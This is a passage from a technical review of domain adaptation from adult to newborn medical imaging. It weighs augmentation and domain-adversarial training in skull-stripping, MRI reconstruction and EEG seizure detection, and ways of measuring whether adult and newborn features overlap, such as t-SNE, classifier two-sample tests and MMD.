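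Reweighting makes ordinary matching compatible with this assumption. In the example, each diseased adult gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each healthy adult a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. The weighted adult data then has the same 40% disease rate as the newborn data, so matching the two feature distributions no longer forces any errors.

The developer has to know how common the disease is in newborns. Hospital records may supply the figure. Otherwise the developer can estimate it from the model's own output. Suppose that the model detects 90% of cases in adults, gives false alarms in 5% of healthy adults and flags 39% of newborns. If its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in newborns, the share *π* with the disease satisfies

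$$0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)=0.39$$

which gives *π* = 0.40. But if the model mistakes normal newborn anatomy for disease and gives false alarms in 20% of healthy newborns, the true share is only about 27%. The correction then relies on the very stability between age groups that the developer cannot take for granted.

Matching by outcome has a similar weakness because it requires newborn labels. Without them, a developer can use the model's predictions as provisional labels. If the model wrongly labels a healthy newborn as diseased, training moves that newborn's features towards those of diseased adults and reinforces the error.

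Matching feature distributions doesn't help when the meaning of a finding changes between groups. For example, a model that judges heart size from the ratio of heart to chest width needs information about whether the patient is an adult or a newborn, because the normal limit differs. The method in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) keeps information about the domain for this reason. On pictures in four artistic styles, this raised average accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small pretrained image model, and by less than 0.4 percentage points with two larger versions. The method requires labelled examples from several domains. A network trained only on adults cannot learn the newborn limit, so a developer would have to program it in or add labelled newborn data.

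### What carries over to segmentation and reconstruction

A segmentation network classifies every voxel, so the same arguments apply with voxels in place of patients. The sample-size guarantees do not apply directly, because neighbouring voxels are not independent. Skull-stripping is well suited to matching in one respect, because brain tissue is labelled brain at every age. A single network should therefore be able to do well on both groups, so *J* should be small.

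The prevalence problem remains. Suppose the brain fills 10% of an adult scan and 4% of a newborn scan. A network whose voxel features have the same distribution in both scans would mark 10% of the newborn scan as brain. Even if that region included the whole brain, the Dice coefficient would be only 2 × 4/(10 + 4) ≈ 0.57. Cropping and rescaling the scans so that the brain fills a similar share of each would avoid most of this error.

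Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* that a model's accuracy is limited if it uses only features that are equally informative in every domain. Such a model discards other information in the image that would improve its accuracy within each domain.

Diaz and colleagues therefore gave a segmentation network both the image and stable features from a second, frozen network. They hid random parts of this input during training so that the network could not rely on the image alone. Compared with plain training, this method raised the Dice score from 0.574 to 0.675 when the network moved from CT to MRI of abdominal organs, and from 0.246 to 0.478 for a similar change in scans of the brain's blood vessels. When the network moved from mild and moderate heart disease to severe disease, the score rose only from 0.636 to 0.658,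 and most competing methods scored within about a point of one another. None of the six datasets covered transfer to newborns, but these results suggest that differences in contrast are easier to overcome than differences in anatomy.

The theory fits reconstruction less closely because the output is an image. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the bounds to many other losses in *Domain Adaptation* (2009), but the proof above uses the triangle inequality, which requires that the loss between two outputs not exceed the sum of their losses to a third. The loss that Moore and colleagues used, 1 − SSIM, can violate this inequality. Take three patches with the same pattern and mean brightness but contrasts of 1, 2 and 3. Ignoring the small constants in the formula, the loss is 0.20 between the first two patches and 0.08 between the last two, but the loss between the first and the third is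 0.40, which exceeds the sum of 0.28.

The support problem still applies: where k-space data are missing, matching cannot supply newborn anatomy that the training images lack.

Moore and colleagues' discriminator reduces a different distance from the one in the bound. Let *A* stand for the original adult images, *A′* for the edited ones and *N* for newborn images. The distances between their features satisfy

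$$d(A,N)\le d(A,A')+d(A',N)$$

The discriminator compares *A* with *A′*, so it lowers only *d(A, A′)*. Even if that distance falls to zero, the distance to newborns is still *d(A′, N)*, which reflects whatever the edit does not reproduce. Omidi and colleagues' discriminator receives real newborn scans, so it does act on the distance in the bound.

### Comparisons with plain training

Adversarial training shows little benefit on general benchmarks when no target data are available. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints results from two standard tests, in which networks are trained on several image collections and tested on a new one. On the test with four artistic styles, plain training averaged 85.5% accuracy, adversarial training 83.7% and its class-conditional version 82.6%. The gap was largest on sketches, where adversarial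 training scored 73.5% and plain training 79.3%. On the other test, adversarial training was slightly ahead, with 78.6% against 77.5%.

According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the same benchmark work showed that carefully tuned plain training matches or beats prominent alternatives. Outside imaging, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) similarly found that no alternative training objective was significantly better than plain training overall, and that several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings. A new method for newborns should therefore have to beat a well-tuned network trained on the same augmented images.

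The evidence is more favourable when unlabelled target images are available. Xiong and colleagues compared ten adaptation methods, three of them adversarial, on eleven transfers between medical datasets. When they used target labels to choose the best version of each method, the methods on average beat a network without adaptation in ten of the eleven transfers. These scores are somewhat inflated because they used the same images to choose the versions and to score them.

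Choosing a model is much harder without target labels. The best automatic selection rule for each transfer picked models that were on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best available. Some rules picked adapted models that were worse than no adaptation. The loss was largest, at 10.6 points, in the transfer to children's X-rays, where the best model reached 89.7% and the selected one 79.1%. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule favouring the model that agrees most with the others reached 82.1% on this transfer. Choosing the model that did best on a labelled 5% of the children's validation images gave 85.0%.

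## Experiments that combine augmentation and adversarial training

Researchers have tested the combination on transfer from adult to newborn data in two tasks, skull-stripping and reconstruction. The teams overlap, and both used newborn scans from the Alberta Children's Hospital, so their results are not independent.

### Skull-stripping

Omidi and colleagues trained four versions of a three-dimensional U-Net on labelled T1-weighted scans of 243 adults. The first used only the original scans, the second added contrast-inverted copies, the third added a discriminator that separated adult from newborn scans, and the fourth added both. The two versions with a discriminator also received unlabelled scans of five newborns.

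The test set contained 12 other adults and five other newborns, with hand-drawn brain outlines on ten slices per newborn. The researchers used two more newborn scans for validation, but these had no outlines, so they could not be used to pick the network that outlined newborn brains best.

Besides the Dice coefficient, the researchers measured the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance between the predicted and hand-drawn outlines. This is the value that 95% of the distances from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other do not exceed. A lower value is better. An outline that strays far from the brain in one place raises this distance but may hardly change the Dice coefficient.

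Two existing programs whose training data included infants served as comparisons. One was the randomised-contrast program from *SynthStrip* (2022). The other was Hippodeep, originally a program for outlining the hippocampus, which was trained on more than 5,000 scans.

| Program | Newborn Dice | Newborn Hausdorff distance | Adult Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 0.079 | 8.92 | 0.951 |
| U-Net with contrast inversion | 0.386 | 6.63 | 0.950 |
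| U-Net with adversarial training | 0.609 | 5.51 | 0.951 |
| U-Net with both | 0.916 | 3.66 | 0.952 |
| Hippodeep | 0.922 | 3.80 | 0.958 |
| SynthStrip | 0.941 | 3.16 | 0.943 |

The plain network failed almost completely on newborns, with a Dice of 0.079. If it marked nothing outside the brain, that score would mean it found about 4% of the brain. Age may not be the only reason. The scanners also differed, and the newborn scans had voxels of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 mm, compared with 1 × 1 × 1 mm for the adult scans.

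Contrast inversion alone left the newborn score below 0.4. Either reversed contrast explains only part of the failure, or the inverted scans imitated newborn contrast too crudely. Adversarial training alone did better, but it used five real newborn scans from the hospital where the test scans were made, while inversion alone used none. The gain from adversarial training therefore reflects both the method and the additional data.

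### Do the two gains add up?

Adversarial training raised the newborn Dice score by 0.530 without contrast inversion and by 0.529 with it. The network with both remedies gained 0.837, the sum of their separate gains. Inversion and adversarial training therefore appear to have corrected largely different errors, since the second would have added little if both had corrected the same ones.

The match is probably exact only by chance. On the Hausdorff distance, the separate improvements add up to 5.70, but the network with both remedies improved by only 5.26. The Dice scale also has an upper limit of 1, and a gain from 0.4 to 0.9 may be harder than one from 0.1 to 0.6. The network with both remedies had less room to improve, so the equal gains neither confirm nor rule out that inversion makes adversarial training easier.

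Results also varied more with either remedy alone. The standard deviation of the newborn Dice score was 0.152 with inversion, 0.185 with adversarial training and 0.032 with both. Five babies is a small sample, and ten slices from one baby are not independent tests, but the differences among the four networks are still large enough to be convincing. The Dice difference of 0.007 between the combined network and Hippodeep is too small to be convincing, and the combined network did slightly better on the Hausdorff distance.

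Training each network took 450 epochs of about 15 minutes, or nearly five days on one graphics processor. Repeating every version several times to see how much the scores vary by chance would therefore take a lot of computing time.

### Comparison with programs trained on infants

SynthStrip scored almost the same on newborns (0.941) as on adults (0.943), so the newborn scans were not inherently harder to outline. Its newborn score is a useful target for the U-Net, and the combined network came within 0.026 of it without any newborn labels.

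For skull-stripping newborn scans today, these results favour SynthStrip, which is free to download and needs no retraining. The experiment is more informative about tasks without labelled infant data. It shows that adult labels, an approximate edit and a few unlabelled newborn scans can recover most of the accuracy of a program trained with infant labels, at least when the correct answer means the same thing at every age.

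The remedies did not reduce accuracy on adults, for whom the four U-Nets' Dice scores lay within 0.002 of one another. This is probably because a network can outline the brain without relying on which tissue is brighter, so suppressing that information during training does little harm.

The second method by Omidi and colleagues, with synthetic images added, reached a Dice score of 0.931 on newborn scans, 0.015 higher than the first method. The difference is about half the standard deviation of either result, so it is weak evidence that synthetic images helped. In *Unsupervised and Weakly Supervised Domain Adaptation of MRI Skull-Stripping Models*, Omidi (2025) then added roughly labelled newborn scans to the training data, which improved the results further.

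### Reconstruction without newborn training data

Moore and colleagues trained an established reconstruction network, the end-to-end variational network, on the 50 adult volumes in three ways. The adult-only model learned from original scans. The mixed model learned from equal numbers of original and edited scans, and the mixed-adversarial model added a discriminator that separated original from edited scans. All three models then reconstructed the 30 newborn volumes.

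These were the newborn results at R = 8. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Model | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-only | 0.766 ± 0.037 | 26.26 ± 0.78 dB |
| Mixed | 0.814 ± 0.035 | 29.56 ± 0.83 dB |
| Mixed-adversarial | 0.848 ± 0.031 | 29.43 ± 0.83 dB |

Augmentation with the edited scans raised SSIM by 0.048, about three-fifths of the total gain, and the adversarial term raised it by a further 0.034. The edited scans also raised PSNR by 3.30 dB, which means that the squared error fell by more than half, but the adversarial term lowered PSNR by 0.13 dB.

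At R = 4, the mixed-adversarial model had the best newborn scores, with an SSIM of 0.924 and a PSNR of 33.98 dB. The adult-only model had an SSIM of 0.866, and the mixed model scored in between. The adversarial term improved SSIM at both accelerations but PSNR only at R = 4.

If the standard deviations at R = 8 describe the spread across the 30 scans, the SSIM gain from the adversarial term is about four times its standard error, while the PSNR loss is only 0.6 times its standard error. By this rough calculation, the SSIM gain is larger than chance variation among babies, but the PSNR loss is not. Every model reconstructed the same scans, but the calculation treats their scores as if they came from different babies. A test that compares the models scan by scan could therefore detect smaller differences. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs of the same model.

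### What the adversarial term contributed

The skull-stripping study could test each remedy alone, but the reconstruction study cannot test adversarial training without augmentation. Its discriminator separates original from edited scans, so it cannot be trained without edited scans. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of the adversarial term only when it is added to augmentation.

The adversarial term brought the larger gain in skull-stripping, whereas augmentation helped more in reconstruction. One plausible reason is that only the skull-stripping discriminator was trained on real newborn scans. The tasks and scores also differ, so the two studies cannot confirm this explanation.

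The adversarial term improved newborn reconstruction even though training used no newborn scans. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit captured relevant parts of the real difference between adults and newborns. They support this with t-SNE plots in which newborn and adult features overlapped more after adversarial training, but they state that their results do not prove that more similar features caused the better scores.

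Alternatively, the adversarial term may have regularized the network in a general way that would have helped with any unfamiliar images. A control experiment could test this by training the discriminator to separate original scans from copies edited in a way unrelated to newborns, such as by adding noise, while the task network trains on the same images as before. If scores on newborn scans rose just as much, the newborn-like edit would not explain the adversarial gain.

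### The cost on adult scans

The adversarial term made adult reconstructions less accurate. At R = 4, the PSNR on adult scans fell from 38.37 dB with the mixed model to 35.29 dB with the mixed-adversarial model. This drop, which Moore and colleagues describe as slight, means that the squared error doubled and the typical error at a pixel rose from about 1.2% to 1.7% of the brightest value.

A hospital could avoid this decline by keeping a separate model for adults, but the decline matters more as a clue to what adversarial training does to the network. Moore and colleagues note that the networks minimised a loss based on SSIM, which may explain why SSIM improved more reliably than PSNR. However, the mixed model minimised the same loss, and the difference appeared only when they added the discriminator, so the choice of loss cannot fully explain it.

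A small error in overall brightness is one possible cause. Suppose an image's root-mean-square brightness is 30% of its maximum. A reconstruction that was 4% too bright throughout would then gain about as much squared error as the adult scans did at R = 4, if the brightness error were unrelated to its other errors. Its SSIM would fall by less than 0.002, because SSIM depends mainly on the pattern within each patch. Such an error would not be surprising in a network whose discriminator penalises information about contrast. Rescaling each reconstruction to the brightness of its reference before computing PSNR would show whether this is the cause.

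This loss of accuracy did not appear in skull-stripping, where the correct output contains no contrast. Developers who want to apply adversarial training to reconstruction therefore cannot assume from the skull-stripping results that it will preserve accuracy on the source population.

### A specialist's view of the images

A neonatal specialist on Moore and colleagues' team also examined the reconstructions and considered the newborn images from all three models adequate for clinical interpretation at R = 4. The specialist ranked the mixed-adversarial model first, the adult-only model second and the mixed model last.

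This ranking conflicts with the scores, which were better for the mixed model than for the adult-only model. The specialist saw higher and sharper contrast in the adult-only images. At R = 4, then, the edited scans improved the scores but made the images look somewhat worse to the specialist. The adversarial term seems to have more than offset this loss of visual quality, but it is unclear why, because the mixed and adversarial models trained on the same softened copies.

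At R = 8, the specialist found none of the newborn images adequate, though the mixed-adversarial model's images were less blurred than the others and showed white and grey matter slightly more distinctly. On adult scans, all the images were of high quality, though slightly less sharp at R = 8. The differences among the models were harder to see than on newborn scans, so the doubled squared error at R = 4 was evidently not easy to notice.

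The remedies did not turn unusable newborn images into usable ones at either acceleration, because the model trained only on adult data already produced adequate images at R = 4 and even the best images at R = 8 were inadequate. The remedies might make a practical difference at an intermediate setting such as R = 6, which could be tested without new scans. A single reader, who was also one of the researchers, judged the images, so other readers who do not know which model produced each image should repeat the assessment.

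### How much of the gap remains

One possible measure of success is how close newborn scores come to adult ones. At R = 4, the adult-only model's SSIM was 0.072 lower on newborns than on adults, and the mixed-adversarial model raised the newborn score by 0.058, about 80% of that gap. At R = 8, the gap was about 0.15 and the gain was 0.082, about 55%.

These percentages assume that a perfect remedy would give newborns the same SSIM as adults, which need not be true. Noise in the reference image alone can lower the highest score that a network can realistically reach. Take a reconstruction that shows the anatomy perfectly but none of the reference's noise. Ignoring the small constants in the formula, its SSIM in a patch is

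$$\frac{2\sigma_s^2}{2\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the anatomy's brightness and $\sigma_n^2$ that of the noise. If the noise variance is 5% of the anatomy's variance, the score is 0.976. If it is 20%, the score is 0.909. Newborn tissue has weak contrast and small voxels give little signal, so newborn references could well have a lower limit than adult ones. In that case the remedies closed more of the avoidable gap than the percentages suggest.

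For skull-stripping, the reference point was SynthStrip, which was trained partly on infant data and tested on the same babies. The reconstruction study has no equivalent. A network trained on raw newborn data and tested on other newborns would show how accurate this design can be. Without that comparison, the results show that the remedies help, but not how far they fall short of training on newborns.

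### Aligning scans from two groups of newborns

Grigorescu and colleagues used adversarial training for a smaller shift, between two groups of newborns scanned at or near term-equivalent age. The source scans came from the Developing Human Connectome Project and the target scans from ePrime, a study of babies born early. The projects used different Philips scanners and head coils. In the network that aligned features, the discriminator distinguished source scans from target scans, and in the network that aligned images, it distinguished real ePrime scans from generated ones.

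The researchers had no fully reliable tissue labels for ePrime, so they tested the networks indirectly. They selected 30 babies from each project with similar ages at birth and at scanning, so the two groups should have similar average brain measurements. With the existing labels, mean cortical thickness was 1.73 mm in one group and 1.93 mm in the other. A network unaffected by scanner differences should remove most of this discrepancy.

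The experiments covered a plain network and both adversarial networks, each trained with and without ordinary augmentation. The augmentation rotated and rescaled the scans and added motion, uneven brightness and other artefacts, but it did not imitate the target scans.

| Network | Difference in mean cortical thickness without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Significant | Not significant |
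| Feature alignment | Significant | Not significant |
| Image alignment | Not significant | Not significant |

Ordinary augmentation alone removed the significant difference, but feature alignment alone did not. In the adult-to-newborn skull-stripping study, by contrast, adversarial training alone did better than augmentation alone. The results are compatible, because two groups of newborns share the same general contrast and anatomy. Augmentation may vary the training images enough to cover the difference between two scanners but not between an adult and a newborn.

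Image alignment with augmentation did best on finer measures. With this method, the two groups showed no significant difference in the volumes of five of the six tissue types (all except fluid) or in the thickness of 10 of 11 cortical regions. However, a comparison of 30 babies with 30 others can miss a moderate difference, so the groups may still differ. Similar averages also do not prove that each baby's segmentation is correct.

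The same caution applies to a test of how the correction affects later research. When Grigorescu and colleagues pooled both groups without correction, a thicker frontal cortex at term-equivalent age was associated with lower language scores at 18 to 24 months, although neither group showed a significant link on its own. After correction, the link was no longer significant, but most of the estimated effect remained. The slope changed only from −17.6 to −14.0 on the left side of the brain and from −18.8 to −16.7 on the right.

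### Removing the identity of individual babies

Adversarial training can also treat each patient as a separate domain. *Neonatal Seizure Detection Based on Spatiotemporal Feature Decoupling and Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Xu and Zheng, 2026) applies this approach to EEG recordings of full-term newborns in intensive care. The discriminator was trained to identify which baby a two-second segment came from, while a gradient reversal layer trained the network to make this difficult. All the data came from newborns, so the experiment tests transfer to babies not seen in training, but not transfer from adults to newborns.

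The experiments compared versions of the network with and without adversarial training, and with and without an attention layer, which gives more weight to the electrodes that carry the clearest signs of a seizure. They used the F1 score, which has the same formula as the Dice coefficient, to measure the overlap between the stretches of recording that the network marks as seizure and those that experts mark.

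| | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 0.894 | 0.956 |
| With attention | 0.983 | 0.995 |

Unlike in skull-stripping, the gains here are not additive. Adversarial training raised the simpler network's score by 0.062 but raised the score of the network with attention by only 0.012. Adding the two separate gains in full would have given a score above 1, which is impossible.

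The gain of 0.012 is also smaller than the difference between two of the paper's results for the complete network. In a separate experiment on the amount of training data, the network scored 0.970 when it used all of the data, 0.026 below its main result. The scores probably overstate how well the network would perform in ordinary use. Xu and Zheng selected 30 of the 79 babies in the dataset, favouring those on whom three experts agreed most, which left out many of the difficult recordings. They tested on babies who were not in the training set, but used those babies' scores to decide when to stop training.

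Xu and Zheng describe the resulting features as independent of the patient, but their results make this unlikely. Half of the selected babies had no seizures. If the features had the same distribution in one of these babies as in a baby with seizures in 30% of the stretches, the error rates on the two would add up to at least 30%, as with a disease that differs in frequency between adults and newborns. The complete network correctly classified more than 99% of both seizure and non-seizure stretches in held-out babies. Its features must therefore still have differed between babies with and without seizures, and the network worked well because the adversarial term had not fully removed this difference.

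## Measuring whether adult and newborn features overlap

Moore and colleagues examined the features of their reconstruction networks because a better score on newborns does not prove that adversarial training made adult and newborn features more alike. For each sample, they extracted one vector of averaged bottleneck features, the same features that the discriminator receives during adversarial training. They then used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to plot the vectors of original adult, edited adult and newborn test samples in two dimensions.

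In the mixed model, the original and edited adult samples were partly separate, especially at R = 8, and the newborn samples formed their own cluster. In the mixed-adversarial model, the two adult groups overlapped slightly more, and the newborn samples overlapped substantially more with both, even though the discriminator had never received newborn samples.

Moore and colleagues treat the plots as qualitative evidence. They write that only further experiments, either removing parts of the method or correlating features with scores, could show whether more similar features caused the better reconstructions. The newborn scans also came from a different hospital, so part of the original separation between adult and newborn features may reflect the scanner rather than age.

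### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE first converts distances between the original vectors into neighbour weights. The weight that point *i* gives to point *j* is

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The weights from each point add up to 1, and the width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly they fall with distance. The user sets one number, the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the software adjusts each width until every point has that perplexity. For example, if a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 4 and its width is 1, the weights are 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005. Their perplexity is 1.6, because nearly all the weight lies on the two nearest points.

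It then averages the weights in both directions and places the points on the plane. A second formula, which falls more slowly with distance, gives each pair on the plane a weight $Q_{ij}$. The software moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i\ne j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Pairs with a large $P_{ij}$ dominate this sum, so the plot mainly keeps near neighbours together. It has little reason to reproduce large distances.

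### What the plots cannot show

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrated the limits of t-SNE plots on artificial data. Two clusters looked about the same size although one was ten times as spread out, because t-SNE expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. In another test, three clusters had 50 points each, and one pair was five times as far apart as another. Low perplexities made all the distances look equal. A perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but when each cluster had 200 points, none of the tested perplexities did.

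A high perplexity can also create overlap. A perplexity of 50 spreads each point's weight over at least 50 others. In a plot with one point for each of 30 babies, every baby would have at least 21 adults among its neighbours, however different the adults were. Moore and colleagues do not state their perplexity. They fixed their random seeds, which makes a plot reproducible but does not show whether another seed would give a similar one. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted a closed loop five times at each perplexity, the runs gave several different shapes at perplexity 2 but looked identical at 50.

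A t-SNE plot can greatly exaggerate the separation between groups in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, using the fact that adding a constant *C* to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. The constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of $P_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Suppose that all distances are 1 within two groups and 3 between them. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these to about 10.05 and 10.44. Distances between the groups go from three times as large as those within them to only 4% larger, yet t-SNE draws the same plot. Bergam and colleagues also made a clear pair of clusters disappear from a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data.

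### Criticism and defence

Such plots are most sharply disputed in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and often use a plot to judge whether cells from two experiments mix, much as Moore and colleagues did with adults and newborns. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared such plots with the full data by counting how many of each cell's nearest neighbours came from the same experiment. In one version of a mouse-embryo dataset, the cells were well mixed in the full data but looked less so in the plot. In a version with different scaling, some populations were completely unmixed but looked well mixed. These plots used UMAP, a close relative of t-SNE, and they found similar distortions with t-SNE. Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive even for exploring data.

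Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that preserving distances is the wrong test. They reanalysed three of the datasets and found that t-SNE and UMAP preserved fewer than 40% of each cell's exact nearest neighbours, but that a cell's neighbours in the plot correctly indicated its type more than 90% of the time. They recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, also advise against basing definitive claims on a two-dimensional plot. They recommend drawing the points in random order, since a large group drawn last can hide a small one.

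Given this defence, Moore and colleagues' plots show fairly convincingly that newborn features differed from adult ones in the mixed model, but not that the difference disappeared in the mixed-adversarial model. Because t-SNE does not receive the population labels, a cluster made up only of newborns is unlikely to arise by chance, even if the plot exaggerates its distance from the adults. Apparent mixing is weaker evidence of overlap, because two groups can differ in ways that a two-dimensional plot does not show. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents several datasets with distinct groups that t-SNE failed to separate at any perplexity tried.

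### A new classifier on frozen features

A more direct check, once the network is trained, is to train a new classifier to tell adult features from newborn features. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The researcher labels the features by population, splits them at random into a training set and a test set, trains the classifier on the training set and measures its accuracy on the test set. If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

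The discriminator from adversarial training cannot replace the new classifier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which the dataset inferred from language and location. The discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggested that the features no longer revealed race. But a new classifier with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and one tested on features from tweets that the network had never processed reached 59.7%. Without adversarial training, a new classifier had reached 64.5%, so the method removed only some of the information. One likely reason the new classifier did better than the discriminator is that it was trained on fixed features for as long as necessary, while the discriminator was trained on features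 that kept changing.

An accuracy near 50% is weak evidence of overlap when there are few patients. With 30 adults and 30 newborns in the test set, a classifier must get at least 37 of the 60 right for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% will get fewer than 37 right more than half the time. Researchers who want to show overlap need an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the groups differ by more than a chosen margin and requires the data to rule this out. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests.

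### Splitting by patient

All slices from one patient have to be in the same part of the train-test split. If a patient's slices resemble one another closely and some of them are in the training set, a classifier can match the test slices to that patient and assign them to the patient's population. It could then classify every test slice correctly even if adults and newborns had identical feature distributions. An edited adult slice also has to be in the same part of the split as its original.

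Correlated slices also make results look more certain than they are. For *m* slices per patient with a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* slices carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 slices from each of 30 babies and a correlation of 0.8, the 600 slices are worth only about 37. The simplest solution is to average the classifier's output over each patient's slices and count patients.

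### Distances between the two groups

The proxy A-distance converts the classifier's error rate *e* on unseen patients into a distance:

$$\hat d_A=2(1-2e)$$

A classifier error of 0.05 gives a distance of 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2, so the groups are almost completely separable. An error of 0.5 gives 0. For the tweets in Elazar and Goldberg's study, the new classifier's 56.0% accuracy gives a distance of 0.24, while the original discriminator would have given 0. The measure estimates the kind of distance that appears in the error bound.

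The classifier's error should be the average of the error rates in the two groups. With 90 adults and 10 newborns, a classifier that answers "adult" every time has learned nothing, but its overall error of 0.1 gives a distance of 1.6. Its average error is 0.5, which gives the correct distance of 0. Ganin and colleagues trained linear classifiers with many settings and used the lowest test error, which tends to make the distance slightly too large. Choosing the setting on training patients avoids this. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that the distance has no natural cut-off below which two groups count as similar.

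Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. It uses a kernel *k*, a formula that gives two feature vectors a similarity score, for example 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For adults *a* and *a′* and newborns *b* and *b′*,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.8 between adults, 0.7 between newborns and 0.5 across the groups, the result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5. If the similarity across the groups rises to 0.75, the result is 0. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, the true value is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

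If one network's features are all ten times smaller than another's, a kernel of fixed width gives a lower MMD even if the groups are just as separable. Setting the width to the median distance between samples, a common rule that *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes, removes this effect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that kernel scores have no easily interpretable unit. Researchers can judge the size of an MMD by comparing it with the values they get after repeatedly shuffling the population labels among patients.

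Neighbour mixing, the measure that Chari and Pachter used, also works on the full feature vectors. It measures what share of each newborn sample's nearest neighbours are also newborns. Slices from the same baby should not count as neighbours. With 30 babies and 30 adults, perfect mixing would give about 29/59 (49%) and complete separation 100%. Unlike the other measures, neighbour mixing naturally gives each baby its own value.

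| Measure | Complete overlap | Complete separation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a new classifier | 50% | 100% | A weak classifier misses differences |
| Proxy A-distance | 0 | 2 | The same, and no natural cut-off |
| MMD² | 0 | Depends on the kernel | Size is hard to interpret |
| Newborns among a newborn's neighbours | Their share of the sample | 100% | Depends on the number of neighbours |

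### Overlap without accuracy

A network that produces the same features for every image has perfect overlap on the first three measures, but those features cannot be used to distinguish brain from background. Overlap is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how well the network does its task.

The features of healthy newborns can also overlap with those of diseased adults, and the features of diseased newborns with those of healthy adults. All four measures could then indicate complete overlap even though the model misdiagnosed every newborn. Comparing adults and newborns separately for each diagnosis would reveal the error, but this requires knowing the newborns' diagnoses.

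Checking one layer reveals little about the rest of the network, because information can bypass the bottleneck. Moore and colleagues plotted only averaged features from the last refinement module, so newborn and adult features could overlap in the plots but differ in the layers and details that determine the image. At R = 8, the newborn features overlapped with the adult ones, yet the specialist judged the images inadequate.

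### Accuracy without overlap

Suppose a network computes two features, one that indicates disease in the same way at every age and one that indicates age. A classifier can identify newborns perfectly from the second feature, so the proxy A-distance is 2. But if the diagnosis uses only the first feature, it can be equally accurate in both groups.

Ganin and colleagues tested features from an earlier method that learns to restore corrupted inputs, using product reviews. These features had larger proxy A-distances than the raw data, yet an ordinary network was more accurate with them in all 12 transfers between product types. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) reports a similar mismatch. Its method worked well on four datasets, but the distance rose on one, fell on another, and rose in some cases and fell in others on the remaining two.

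With images, however, Ganin and colleagues saw a strong correspondence between overlap in t-SNE plots and accuracy on the target domain. Overlap and accuracy can rise together when differences between the domains cause the network's errors. This relationship did not hold for the product reviews, so it needs to be tested in each new application.

### Relating overlap to error baby by baby

Moore and colleagues' 30 newborn scans would be enough for a first test of whether overlap explains the better reconstructions. Every scan has a complete reference image, so each baby has an error as well as a set of features. The test could proceed as follows:

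1. Freeze the mixed and mixed-adversarial models and run both on the same newborns and on adults not used in training. Save the features of several refinement modules, with and without averaging over the image.
2. For each baby, train a classifier on the features of the other patients and record how confidently it identifies this baby as a newborn. Low confidence means high overlap. Repeat with neighbour mixing, which does not depend on the choice of classifier.
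3. Calculate how much each baby's overlap and reconstruction error changed between the two models.
4. Test whether the babies whose overlap rose most also had the largest fall in error, separately for R = 4 and R = 8 and for SSIM and PSNR.

Comparing changes in overlap and error within each baby removes much of the misleading correlation that noisy scans can cause. A noisy scan may have both unusual features and a high error in every model, which would link low overlap to high error even if neither affected the other. The analysis should still account for age at the scan, head size and noise, because these could influence how much a baby benefits from adversarial training.

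With 30 babies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. The test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 about 80% of the time, but one of 0.3 only about a third of the time, so a non-significant result would rule out only a strong relationship. Retraining the networks with different adversarial weights and random seeds would show whether any link holds beyond one pair of models.

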